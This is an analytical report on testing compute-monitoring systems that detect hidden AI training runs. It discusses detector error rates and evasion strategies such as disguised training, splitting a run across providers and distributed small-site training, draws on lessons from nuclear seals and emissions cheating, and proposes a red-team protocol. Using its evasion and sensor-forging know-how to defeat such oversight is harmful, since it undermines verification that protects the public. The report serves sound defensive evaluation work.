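A false-alarm rate that seems low on one chip can be unmanageable on a large site. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. That is about 2.7 a day, so 10,000 such monitors would raise about 27,000 a day. If an inspector needed ten minutes to dismiss each one, the site would need more than 550 full-time inspectors.

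This calculation assumes that the rate would hold and that the verifier would treat every alarm separately. The rate is very uncertain. At the upper limit for text generation, 6.3 false alarms per GPU per hour, 10,000 busy GPUs would raise 1.5 million false alarms a day.

A sensible verifier would also pool the alarms. A training run worth hiding uses many GPUs at once, so the verifier could react only when many GPUs raise an alarm together. This works only if false alarms on different GPUs are unrelated. In that case, if each false alarm lasted ten seconds, 27,000 a day would mean about three GPUs in alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 500 GPUs would be obvious. But when Kimpson left prompt reading out of the monitor's reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it. A customer who ran an unfamiliar kind of work on 500 GPUs might therefore trigger false alarms on all of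 them at once.

Rahman and Tajdari think scale favors the defender. Disguised training on several GPUs almost never escaped their classifier, while on single GPUs it escaped 6.2% of the time on average, even without white-box attacks. Statistics also give reason to expect large runs to stand out at a shared power meter. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a rhythm shared by *N* GPUs grows in proportion to *N*, while unrelated fluctuations grow only as √*N*. With 10,000 GPUs, the ratio of the shared rhythm to the fluctuations would be 100 times as high as with one GPU.

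This is a good reason to expect a conventional frontier run to be harder to hide than the small runs in the studies. But it depends on the GPUs working in step, and developers are getting better at training with groups of chips that rarely communicate. The supporting experiments also used single servers, and the network between servers differs from the connections inside one.

### From Nvidia's chips to other makers'

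Rahman and Tajdari believe no disguise can remove the extra energy that training uses. They are right about the physics, which applies to any maker's chips and is the best reason to think some form of monitoring could work on Google's or Huawei's.

To infer a chip's workload from its energy use, the verifier has to know how much energy each operation uses on that chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The highest energy per operation was about 25 times the lowest. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two, which is not far below the threefold difference between training and inference on the same text. If the verifier can't observe the chip's clock speed, re-running the declared work on trusted hardware barely helps, because the meter reading would still be compatible with hidden work equal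 to roughly the machine's full capacity.

Differences between manufacturers would add to this uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and the results agreed to within 2–3%, but they did not test another manufacturer's chips. They did calculate the effect of a mismatch in energy per operation between the operator's chips and those of a verifier who re-runs the declared work and knows the clock speed. If the mismatch is at most 0.05 picojoules, the operator could hide work equal to 34% of capacity from the meter. At 0.2 picojoules, which they consider possible between vendors, the figure is about 54%.

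The telemetry classifier did well on Nvidia chip models it had not seen, but all of them report the same counters through the same software library. An operator with chips from several makers could run hidden training on whichever ones the verifier understands least. A monitor that works on 90% of a country's chips could therefore catch far less than 90% of its hidden training.

### From open models to frontier workloads

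New evasion strategies may be a bigger problem for detectors than new models. In an additional test, Gargiulo and Kulp used a hardened detector trained on every evasion strategy but not on the language model running on the chip. It caught 100% of training disguised by three of the strategies. It also caught 86–100% of diluted low-rank adaptation, compared with 48–88% when it had been trained on the models but not on that strategy.

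All of those models were small enough to train on a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari note that today's frontier models often need more than eight GPUs even to serve customers. When a model is split across chips, the chips have to pass intermediate results to each other during inference as well as training. Permitted work would then probably show some of the communication and waiting that help reveal training in smaller experiments. Nobody has published measurements of how much harder this makes it to detect training.

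Permitted work is also far more varied at a commercial site than in a laboratory. Arp and colleagues use the term sampling bias for data that don't represent the conditions in which a system will operate. They found that researchers can often reduce this bias but not remove it, and they recommend discussing it openly and building several different estimates of real conditions. For compute monitoring, that would mean testing the same detector on several operators' ordinary work, which requires their cooperation.

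### From minutes to months

Long training runs give the verifier many chances to notice them, so even a poor detector would be good enough if each hour's chance of detection were independent of the others. A detector with a 1% chance of noticing a run in any given hour would then miss a 30-day run less than once in a thousand times (0.99^720 ≈ 0.0007).

The benefit of repeated checks depends mostly on the assumption that they are independent, but an operator whose disguise works once will use it again. In the facility-meter simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, some of the best-hidden runs would probably have escaped detection however long the verifier watched.

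False alarms accumulate too. An honest site with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each hour would have a 51% chance of at least one in 30 days. The verifier therefore needs a rule that weighs evidence over the whole period, like the one Kimpson and colleagues used. They warn that at a real site, a background job lasting weeks could cause false alarms to cluster, which would undermine that rule.

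Nobody has tested how well these detectors work over months of software updates, replaced chips and new customers. Kimpson's recordings of text generation stayed stable over five days, but those of the idle chip were less stable, and the monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. A verifier could update the detector as conditions changed, but each update would give a dishonest operator another chance to influence what the detector accepts as normal.

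### From the researchers' attacks to a well-funded opponent's

Suppose that a share *s* of all possible evasion strategies would defeat a detector. If researchers pick *k* strategies at random, the chance that the detector catches all of them is (1 − *s*)^*k*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

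For *k* = 4, the bound is 53%. Rahman and Tajdari's multi-GPU result is close to this case, since they tried four families and the detector caught nearly everything. Even if the four had been a random sample, more than half of all multi-GPU strategies might still work. For *k* = 20, the bound is 14%, or about one strategy in seven. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families in all, but the detector missed more than a tenth of the cases in five of them, so their results don't support even that bound.

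The strategies were also not a random sample, because researchers try what they can think of and have time to program. Gargiulo and Kulp write that their attacks are "not intended to provide a comprehensive evaluation".

A real opponent can keep trying strategies in private until one works, rather than choosing one at random. Suppose only 5% of strategies work and each attempt is independent. An opponent who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding one that works, and one who tries 50 has a 92% chance. A state could make far more attempts, especially now that AI agents can write and test the code. The share of strategies that work therefore matters less than how hard it is to find a working one.

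Defenders reply that evasion makes training less efficient. In the published studies, disguises that sometimes worked reduced training speed by between a third and two-thirds, or nearly doubled the computing needed. This should deter a company that competes on cost, because its rivals would get more out of the same chips.

The reply is limited because each measured cost applies to one known strategy. Together the measurements show the most an evader would need to spend, but a cheaper strategy may exist. The deterrent is also weaker for smaller runs. Doubling the cost is a serious obstacle to a billion-dollar run, but it may be trivial for a government whose run is just above a low treaty limit.

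### What extra sensors add

Rahman and Tajdari describe their detection rates as a lower bound, because a verifier with more sensors could only do better. This is true in the sense that the verifier can always ignore an extra sensor, but using one can make the overall result worse. Suppose three sensors each catch 90% of hidden training and falsely flag 1% of honest work, independently of each other. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate nearly triples, and if all three have to agree, the detection rate falls to 73%. The verifier has to find a better way to combine them, and that combination needs its own test.

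Monitoring layers help less the more often they fail together. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of hidden runs would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one run in a thousand. If half of each layer's misses had a common cause, such as a strategy that defeats all three, the layers would together miss about 5%, which is 50 times as many, even though each would still miss 10% when tested separately.

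Different monitoring layers may fail on the same workloads, since telemetry and the supply-cable probe both measure the power draw of the same chip, and both detectors did worst against diluted low-rank adaptation. But Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug detected processor activity that the GPU's telemetry had missed, so some failures are probably separate. None of the published studies tested the same disguised workloads against three layers and counted how often all three missed them.

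Extra sensors may be most useful when the operator can falsify some of the readings, a case the detection studies excluded. An operator who forged the telemetry would then also have to make it match the current in the cable and the building's power consumption. However, an operator who controls the chips could run a permitted workload and record all the matching readings in advance. At least one sensor therefore has to be outside the operator's control.

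### Splitting the work across providers

A monitor can work perfectly at one site and still miss a prohibited run if the operator does only part of the run there. Researchers call splitting a run this way compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit into smaller sums to avoid a reporting rule. The parts can run in sequence or at the same time. A test at a single site can't show whether a verifier would catch this, because every reading there may be accurate and every job may be below the limit.

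Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could catch it together. Their method has four steps:

1. Each provider records a job's total operations, its speed and the data rate between its nodes. If any of these exceeds a set level, the provider marks the job as potential training.
2. The providers, or a central body, collect all the marked jobs belonging to one customer.
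3. They add up jobs that follow one another, and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data.
4. If the combined total or speed exceeds the legal threshold, they flag the customer for inspection.

The thresholds in the first step have to be low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest marking jobs from 10^24. This leaves a hundredfold margin, so moderate errors in counting operations don't matter much. They also observe that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the work that training needs. Their method is therefore less vulnerable to disguise than a classifier that has to recognize training.

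This approach produces many false alarms. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform 10^24 operations in about a month, so any company with a large customer-facing service would be on the list permanently. Seferis and Fist accept this because being marked leads only to further checks and because few companies can afford frontier training.

They did no experiments, and their argument assumes that there are fewer than ten relevant providers, that each provider knows who its customers are, and that all of them share reports across borders. The method starts from a customer's identity, so someone must also notice when two accounts belong to the same organization. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise concludes that simultaneous splitting would be hard to detect unless providers share information.

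Seferis and Fist acknowledge one technical failure case, which is training split into pieces that hardly need to communicate. They considered this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they knew of had trained models with at most a billion weights. That evidence is out of date, because developers have since trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on separate sites with little communication (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the amount that the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban.

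Rahman modelled an operator that owns its chips and spreads them over sites too small to register under that treaty, which requires registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The sites have only ordinary internet connections, and the operator has about two years. Rahman reduces the number of operations performed to allow for slow communication, then reduces it again if memory limits at each site force the operator to train a model that is too small for its data. The result is the amount of ordinary, well-planned training that would produce an equally good model.

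| Limit (operations) | Where it comes from | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is the most worrying and the best supported, because it requires only two or three times as much computing as Covenant-72B. The last row is much more speculative. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated by a factor of up to 250. Even if the estimate is right, the operator would spend $3.8 billion on a model no better than ordinary training could produce with a fifth of the computing.

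These sites would have no monitors, so better detectors wouldn't help. Rahman also expects little from watching internet traffic, since the sites could manage with less bandwidth than an average American home connection. Seferis and Fist do rely on data exchange to link simultaneous jobs, but they are writing about cloud providers, who can observe all of a known customer's traffic, while Rahman's operator is hidden among millions of broadband users. Seferis and Fist's method could therefore work for cloud tenants and still be useless against an operator with its own chips.

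A treaty might also make slow, scattered training more attractive. Today it makes little sense to train for a very long time, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake the run. Rahman uses a simple formula for the longest sensible run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

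This is about four and a half months at current growth rates, or about two years if a treaty slowed all three as much as Rahman assumes. A successful treaty would therefore weaken Seferis and Fist's premise that developers want to finish within about 18 months. It would also give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to find the operator.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically within a decade. Rahman is less pessimistic and argues that tracking chips, limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, rewarding whistleblowers and carrying out inspections could together make up for that loss. Most of those measures depend on what happens outside the data centre, so testing a monitoring system can't measure their success.

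### Acting on an alarm and trusting an all-clear

How good a detector has to be depends on what the verifier does with its output. Suppose one site in a hundred hides a prohibited run, and over a month a mediocre detector catches half of the hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sites. With these illustrative numbers, the same detector performs very differently in two uses.

If 100 of 10,000 sites are hiding a run, and the detector flags 50 of them along with 495 honest sites, a flagged site has about a 9% chance of hiding a run, compared with 1% before it was flagged. That is far too low to accuse anyone, but it is a good reason to inspect the flagged sites first, because inspectors would find about nine times as many violations per visit as they would by choosing sites at random.

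The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. After a month without one, a site still has about a 0.5% chance of hiding a training run, which is half the chance it had before. A state that gives up its own training because the detector hasn't flagged its rival's sites needs a detector that very rarely misses a hidden run, even one that uses an unpublished evasion strategy.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without establishing that anyone broke the rules. Detectors like today's could be useful in that role before anyone has shown that they can support a treaty on their own. A cloud provider could use one to decide which customers to question, and a regulator could use one to decide where to send staff. Both would still need to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary work, because they can investigate only so many cases. They would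 also need a way to find out whether anyone broke the rules, such as checking job records that the operator can't alter after the alarm.

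## How have other fields tested monitoring equipment before relying on it?

Nuclear inspectors, environmental regulators and buyers of security chips already rely on equipment that somebody has a motive to defeat. Their experience gives some idea of what testers are likely to find in a compute-monitoring system and how much confidence a good result would justify.

### Seals on nuclear material

A tamper-indicating seal lets an inspector who examines it properly see that somebody has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, puts seals on containers and on its own monitoring equipment. Compute monitoring would probably need seals too, because a broken seal may be the only sign that an operator has moved a power probe.

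A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent at least 15 years attacking seals. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then close or replace it without the inspector noticing. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs, and the team defeated them all. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team had by then studied 244 designs in detail, including some for nuclear use, and had defeated every one with simple tools. The fastest attack on each seal took a practised person a median of 43 seconds, with tools costing $5. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar of price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

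These numbers are striking, but the standard of proof varied a lot.

| How the team knew that an attack worked | Share of the 393 attacks |
|---|---|
| Blind or double-blind test with the seal's users or inspectors | 7% |
| Users examined attacked seals informally and missed the tampering | 7% |
| Users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work | 22% |
| A briefing convinced the users | 30% |
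| The team's own judgement, with no users to ask | 34% |

Only about 28 attacks went through a rigorous blind test. The team had also built nearly two dozen prototypes of a different kind of seal, so it had some interest in showing that existing seals were poor. Later results still support the same conclusion. Argonne National Laboratory's *The Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team* (2012) reports that the group's successor at another US laboratory had assessed well over 1,000 security devices, systems and programmes by 2012, and had shown how to defeat all of these technologies easily.

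An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. The Los Alamos prototypes instead hold a piece of information from the start and erase it when someone tampers with them, so there is no stored evidence of tampering for the attacker to hide. The IAEA's electronic seal similarly deletes its cryptographic keys if someone opens the housing. A power sensor could do the same, so that an operator who opened it could no longer produce valid reports.

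### Fixing a weakness and testing again

About 60% of the Los Alamos attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people install or inspect the seal. Yet users "almost never implemented" such changes, according to the team, quoted in DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it*. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) partly attributes this to managers, who tend to relax when they hear that a weakness is easy to fix and then never fix it. When managers do make the change, it may create new weaknesses, but they rarely pay for a second assessment to find out.

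Johnston and Garcia describe other problems that resemble those in the GPU studies. Manufacturers often tested their own products and found few flaws. Owners sometimes gave assessors a single seal and wanted it back undamaged, although a thorough assessment may need hundreds. Assessments also had no natural stopping point, because nobody can know whether the best attack has been found.

Johnston and Garcia conclude that an assessment that finds no problems "has zero value". This is too strong for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because if a skilled and well-funded team fails to defeat it, that is some evidence that it is hard to defeat. But the reader has to know how hard the team tried. Johnston and Garcia want each report to give the assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, the number of attacks they devised and practised, the time and money each attack took, and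 any inside information they used. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry paper covers some of these points well, but doesn't give the cost of each evasion strategy to an operator.

The IAEA requires safeguards equipment to be tested before use. According to the 2011 edition of its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, "an independent entity" looks for weaknesses in every seal the agency authorises, and the agency's unattended monitoring systems also undergo vulnerability assessments. Failing an assessment can waste years of development. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) therefore describes bringing in assessors during design, as the IAEA did for a new adhesive seal. This should catch flaws earlier, but assessors who helped to design a seal are no longer fully independent, so somebody else should probably make the final assessment.

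The IAEA also decides in advance what kind of opponent its equipment must withstand. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes this opponent as a state that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. The state can probably get a copy to practise on, can make exact counterfeits of the enclosures, and may know of unpublished software flaws. The IAEA normally assumes what Rahman and Tajdari called a disaster scenario.

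Tolk and Zendel write that equipment the IAEA shares with a nuclear plant's operator needs an additional assessment of the system as the parties will actually use it. If the IAEA can't secure an operator's instrument, it may use the readings only to check other evidence for consistency. Telemetry from an AI operator's own GPUs would currently count as readings from an unsecured instrument.

Independent attackers should likewise test a compute-monitoring system in the form a verifier will use, along with the people who install it and respond to its alarms, and should repeat the test after every significant repair. None of the GPU studies did all of this.

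Such testing will be harder to arrange for AI chips than for seals, because seals are cheap and change slowly. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) notes that the IAEA had used versions of its metal seal for more than 50 years. Staff had to take each used seal back to headquarters for examination, and a Sandia researcher told Nuclear Engineering International that their inspection was "relatively subjective". According to the IAEA's *Small device, big effect*, the agency tried out prototypes in field conditions and has now adopted a replacement that inspectors can check on site. Nvidia brings out a new generation of data-centre chips about once a year, so assessors of compute monitors would have far less time to learn from experience. They also can't expect to be given hundreds of GPU servers to take apart.

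### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a warhead. They could measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement might reveal how the warhead works. That would endanger the host country's security, and if the inspectors came from a country without nuclear weapons, it could also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

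Britain and Norway have worked together since 2007 on verifying warhead dismantlement through the UK–Norway Initiative, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. One of the project's two strands was an information barrier, a device that measures an object but gives inspectors only an answer that both sides have agreed is safe to share, such as "yes" or "no".

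The host has to certify the device, which means making sure that it can't leak secrets. The inspector has to authenticate it, which means making sure that it reports correctly and doesn't just show "yes" whatever is in the container. These aims conflict because the easiest way to check the answer would be to look at the detailed measurements, which the host can't allow. Custody is also a problem, because the host may suspect a hidden transmitter if the inspector was the last to handle the device alone, and the inspector may suspect that the answer is fixed if the host had it last.

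The UK government requires both sides to confirm that the equipment meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only its agreed tasks. The British and Norwegian teams tried to make this possible by designing the hardware and software together, so that neither side had to accept the other's finished product.

Spare copies can also help reveal tampering. Suppose the two sides have ten identical devices, choose one at random for the measurement and let the inspector take the other nine apart. If the host had secretly altered one, there would be a 10% chance that it was used for the measurement and a 90% chance that the inspector examined it. The host can take some copies apart for its own reasons, but it would have to keep the device that measured the warhead, because that device may still contain secrets. This method assumes that taking a device apart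 would reveal an alteration.

Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections with a mock weapon. In the June 2009 exercise, evaluated in UK-Norway Initiative (2010), Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector. They swapped roles in 2010, so each side had to deal with the other's concerns. The second exercise focused more on how the host's safety and security rules hinder an inspector.

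*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) shows that Britain and Norway were still working on the information barrier eight years after they began. By then, they had also held six exercises with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States to study what makes people trust an inspection. A separate programme run by Britain and the United States held workshops on authentication in 2009 and 2014, according to the US Department of Energy (2017). No arms-control treaty yet uses an information barrier to verify warhead dismantlement.

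For compute monitoring, the operator and the verifier must both be able to approve the same device. An adversarial test therefore needs two kinds of attacker. One should try to hide training from the monitor, and the other should try to use the monitor to steal a model or customers' data. The published GPU studies include only the first kind. The second could matter even for a simple power probe, because a very fast sensor might pick up more than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with far fewer readings, so the operator could reasonably ask for a slower sensor. However, nobody has shown how much a slower sensor would protect the operator's secrets.

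An AI chip is much harder to approve than an information barrier, which is built to perform one check on a stationary object. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors, and taking one apart wouldn't convince a foreign government that an identical-looking chip had not been tampered with. Joint approval is more promising for separate probes and network taps, which the two sides could design together and keep simple. Even these may need software updates during use, and both sides would have to approve the device again after each update.

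### Diesel cars that recognised the official test

Regulators used to approve diesel cars mainly by testing them on laboratory rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this pattern and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, so its cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

The team that exposed this was studying how much diesel cars in the United States polluted in ordinary use, which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know. It wasn't looking for fraud. Team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the study and received about $69,000.

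Researchers at West Virginia University (WVU) fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* explains that they tested two of the three on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory as well, so that they could compare the same car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much.

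The team's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), appeared in May 2014, but the US Environmental Protection Agency didn't publicly accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. The road measurements showed that something was wrong but not why, and a university can't force a carmaker to explain the results. California's regulator took the investigation further, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the team's engineers, who also admits that "serendipity played a major role".

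Testing on the road has since become much more common. The same university team later tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles on the road and in the laboratory (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). The European Union now requires a road test before it approves a new type of car. ICCT (2014) mentions a working group that was already preparing this change, so the scandal was not the original reason for it. Nobody has shown that the problem is over. Six years after the original study, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered cheating software among the unknowns about American cars.

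At least part of any check on an operator should therefore happen without the operator knowing. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can stop training for the day. Kimpson's power monitor has a similar weakness, because the operator knows when the verifier is making the reference recordings. A monitor's builders shouldn't know the test in advance either, and Lucid Computing has accepted this condition for its testbed.

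Cars are much easier to test in secret than data centres, because a researcher can borrow a car without telling the manufacturer but can't borrow a working data centre without telling its operator. A second instrument can also measure a car's actual emissions, but none reliably reveals hidden training, so testers have to hide some themselves to know what the monitor should have found. This is also more expensive than testing cars. The West Virginia team's grant would have covered less than a tenth of the hardware for one of the small hidden sites in Rahman's model.

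### Certified chips with a hidden flaw

Most buyers of security chips rely on certificates instead of testing the chips themselves. Under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, the manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to test its product against a fixed set of requirements. A government programme then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, the manufacturer first sets out which threats the product is supposed to withstand. A laboratory then evaluates those claims at one of seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluation was more thorough, but the product isn't necessarily more secure.

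In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed a serious flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can work out those primes can work out the private key. This is normally impractical, but Infineon's software found primes by a shortcut that gave them a recognisable structure, so an attacker had far fewer possibilities to try. The attacker needed only the public key and some computing power. For a 2048-bit key, Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimate of the time needed as about 50 years on one processor, or a month on 600.

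Both certification schemes had missed the flaw. It had been present in certified devices since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' own account, and some of those devices had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a security company's commentary, calls EAL5+ "a pretty extensive certification". The evaluations may still have helped find other kinds of flaw, but for at least five years they gave buyers false confidence in the keys.

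Microsoft, Google and other companies released updates, and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, advised users to replace vulnerable keys and devices. Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online, contained the chips. Estonia blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates for them. Officials had found no sign of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Estonia could recover fairly quickly because it knew which cards had the flaw and had a way to replace their keys.

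Some of the chips affected by the Infineon flaw sign computers' attestation reports, and anyone who recovers such a chip's private key can forge those reports. If a treaty had relied on these keys from 2012, its members would have had to ask in 2017 whether five years of signed reports were genuine. Whoever approves a compute monitor therefore needs to be able to withdraw that approval quickly, and needs other evidence to rely on while the operator replaces the faulty parts.

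Certification could not simply be extended to compute monitoring, because a laboratory needs a standard to test against. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI and points out that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development. Writing such a standard would be difficult because a detector's error rates depend on the workloads it watches. A pass/fail certificate would omit those error rates and the conditions under which the laboratory measured them.

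The standard would also have to change much faster than cryptography standards do. FIPS 140-2, under which some of the flawed devices were certified, dates from 2001, and laboratories were still testing new products against it about twenty years later. A list of AI workloads from five years ago would leave out much of what data centres run today.

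## What would an adequate adversarial test involve?

Compute monitoring has no testing standard of its own, but most of what one would need exists in other fields. Laboratories test fingerprint readers against fake fingers, and reliability engineers know how many consecutive successes are needed to support a given success rate.

The test needs three parties that do not share information until the end. The red team attacks the monitoring system, while the monitoring staff run it and respond to its alarms as they would in real use. A referee knows when the attacks take place and later compares them with the alarms. The test has nine steps.

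1. Fix the claim. The parties write down which chips and dates it covers, what counts as training, and the smallest violation the monitor has to catch. Amodo Design gives inference-only use as an example of a claim, while *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) concentrates on proving that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads. An alarm over an undeclared physics simulation would be a false alarm under the inference-only claim, but a success under the other.
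2. Name the adversary and its budget. The referee states what access the red team has and how many people, months, chips and dollars. A good result then means something like "ten specialists with $2 million failed in six months", which readers can compare with what a real opponent could spend.
3. Freeze the system. The builder hands over the hardware, the software, the alarm threshold and the written rules for responding to alarms, and changes nothing until the test is over. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), an industry standard for devices such as fingerprint readers, also fixes the threshold and applies the same one to both kinds of error. Otherwise a manufacturer could choose a strict setting while the laboratory counts accepted impostors and a lenient one while it counts rejected owners.
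4. Let the red team plan in secret. It lodges a sealed plan with the referee, and the builder doesn't see it, a rule that Lucid Computing has accepted for its testbed.
5. Attack among live workloads. Customers' jobs carry on as usual. The red team also stages decoys, such as equipment changes with no training behind them, so that the staff can't guess from unusual activity in the building that an attack is under way.
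6. Score blind. The monitoring staff record their verdicts before the referee opens the schedule of attacks.
7. Publish the result, good or bad, on terms that everyone accepted before the attacks began.
8. Repair the weaknesses.
9. Retest. The red team repeats the attacks that worked, to check the repairs, and adds new ones, because a repair can open another gap.

Some of this can start on paper, as Cankaya suggests. A paper review takes little effort and saves the red team from spending weeks on a flaw that a reviewer could have found in an afternoon.

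### What the test has to include

The test site needs several nodes joined by the kind of network that large training runs use. The area that Lucid Computing offers to researchers in California is otherwise useful but has no NVLink domain and no InfiniBand (a fast network that connects servers). The company says it is the wrong environment for measuring cluster-scale workloads.

The test should include chips from at least two vendors. Two vendors can't represent all of them, but testing both would show how much of the method carries over and how much the builders have to redo for each new chip.

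The permitted work in the test should be as varied as it is at a commercial site. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics among the ordinary work missing from their experiments. The test should also include unusual but legitimate ways of saving time or electricity. The programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* included the question of how a verifier can distinguish harmless optimisations from deliberate manipulation. A monitor that can't do this will penalise operators for running their chips efficiently. The test should last at least about four weeks so that it can include a software update, a replaced chip and a new customer.

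The red team also has to attack every link in the chain from the claim to the decision.

| Link | Class of attack | The red team succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Work that fits the wording but contributes to training | The verifier confirms the claim anyway |
| Sensor | Tampering during or after installation; contaminated reference recordings | The readings stop reflecting what the chips do, and nobody notices |
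| Path to the verifier | Substituted or replayed readings | The verifier accepts them as genuine |
| Detector | Disguised training | No alarm goes off |
| Decision | Plausible excuses; deliberate floods of false alarms | The staff dismiss a true alarm |

A red team that can choose its target will attack the weakest link, as a real operator would, so the test will reveal little about the other links. The referee should first let the team attack freely, then bar the attack that worked and make the team find another. The decision link deserves particular attention because the published GPU studies left it out. An operator who can trigger false alarms at will may be able to teach the staff to ignore them.

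### What the monitor gives away

A separate team should play a dishonest verifier and try to learn the operator's secrets from the monitor. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues write that monitoring must not expose model architectures, training data or application logic. Amodo Design adds model weights, customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated infrastructure details to that list. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from physical signals and reconstructed users' text from side channels.

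In the simplest leak test, the operator runs one of two models, chosen by coin toss, and the leak team guesses which one it was from everything the verifier would get. A team with no information would be right about half the time. It would get 60 or more right in 100 rounds less than 3% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence of a leak. The team can then try to guess other secrets, such as which of two customers' documents the model was reading. Telling training from inference doesn't count as a leak, because the monitor is meant to reveal that.

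The team should also measure how much data someone could smuggle out through the monitoring equipment. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years to transfer, but a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than three minutes. A limit that protects the weights may therefore fail to protect the ideas behind them. Coarse sensors have an advantage here, as the report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* points out, but the leak test has to use the sensor exactly as the verifier will install it, at full resolution.

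### Four measures

The detection rate should count whole runs, because a verifier needs to know whether it would have found out about a run. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their headline accuracy from 26,496 overlapping half-minute windows, which came from only 1,396 runs. The referee should count a run as detected only if the staff identified it before the deadline and for a reason connected with the run. Otherwise, a monitor that is in false alarm a fifth of the time will be credited with detecting about a fifth of very short hidden runs by chance.

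False alarms should be counted per facility-month rather than per chip, because each facility's staff have to investigate them. A test should report both the number of alarms that need investigating, which is limited by how many the staff can handle, and the number of false findings, in which the staff conclude that an honest operator cheated. A regulator might accept 30 such alarms in a month but hardly any false findings in a decade.

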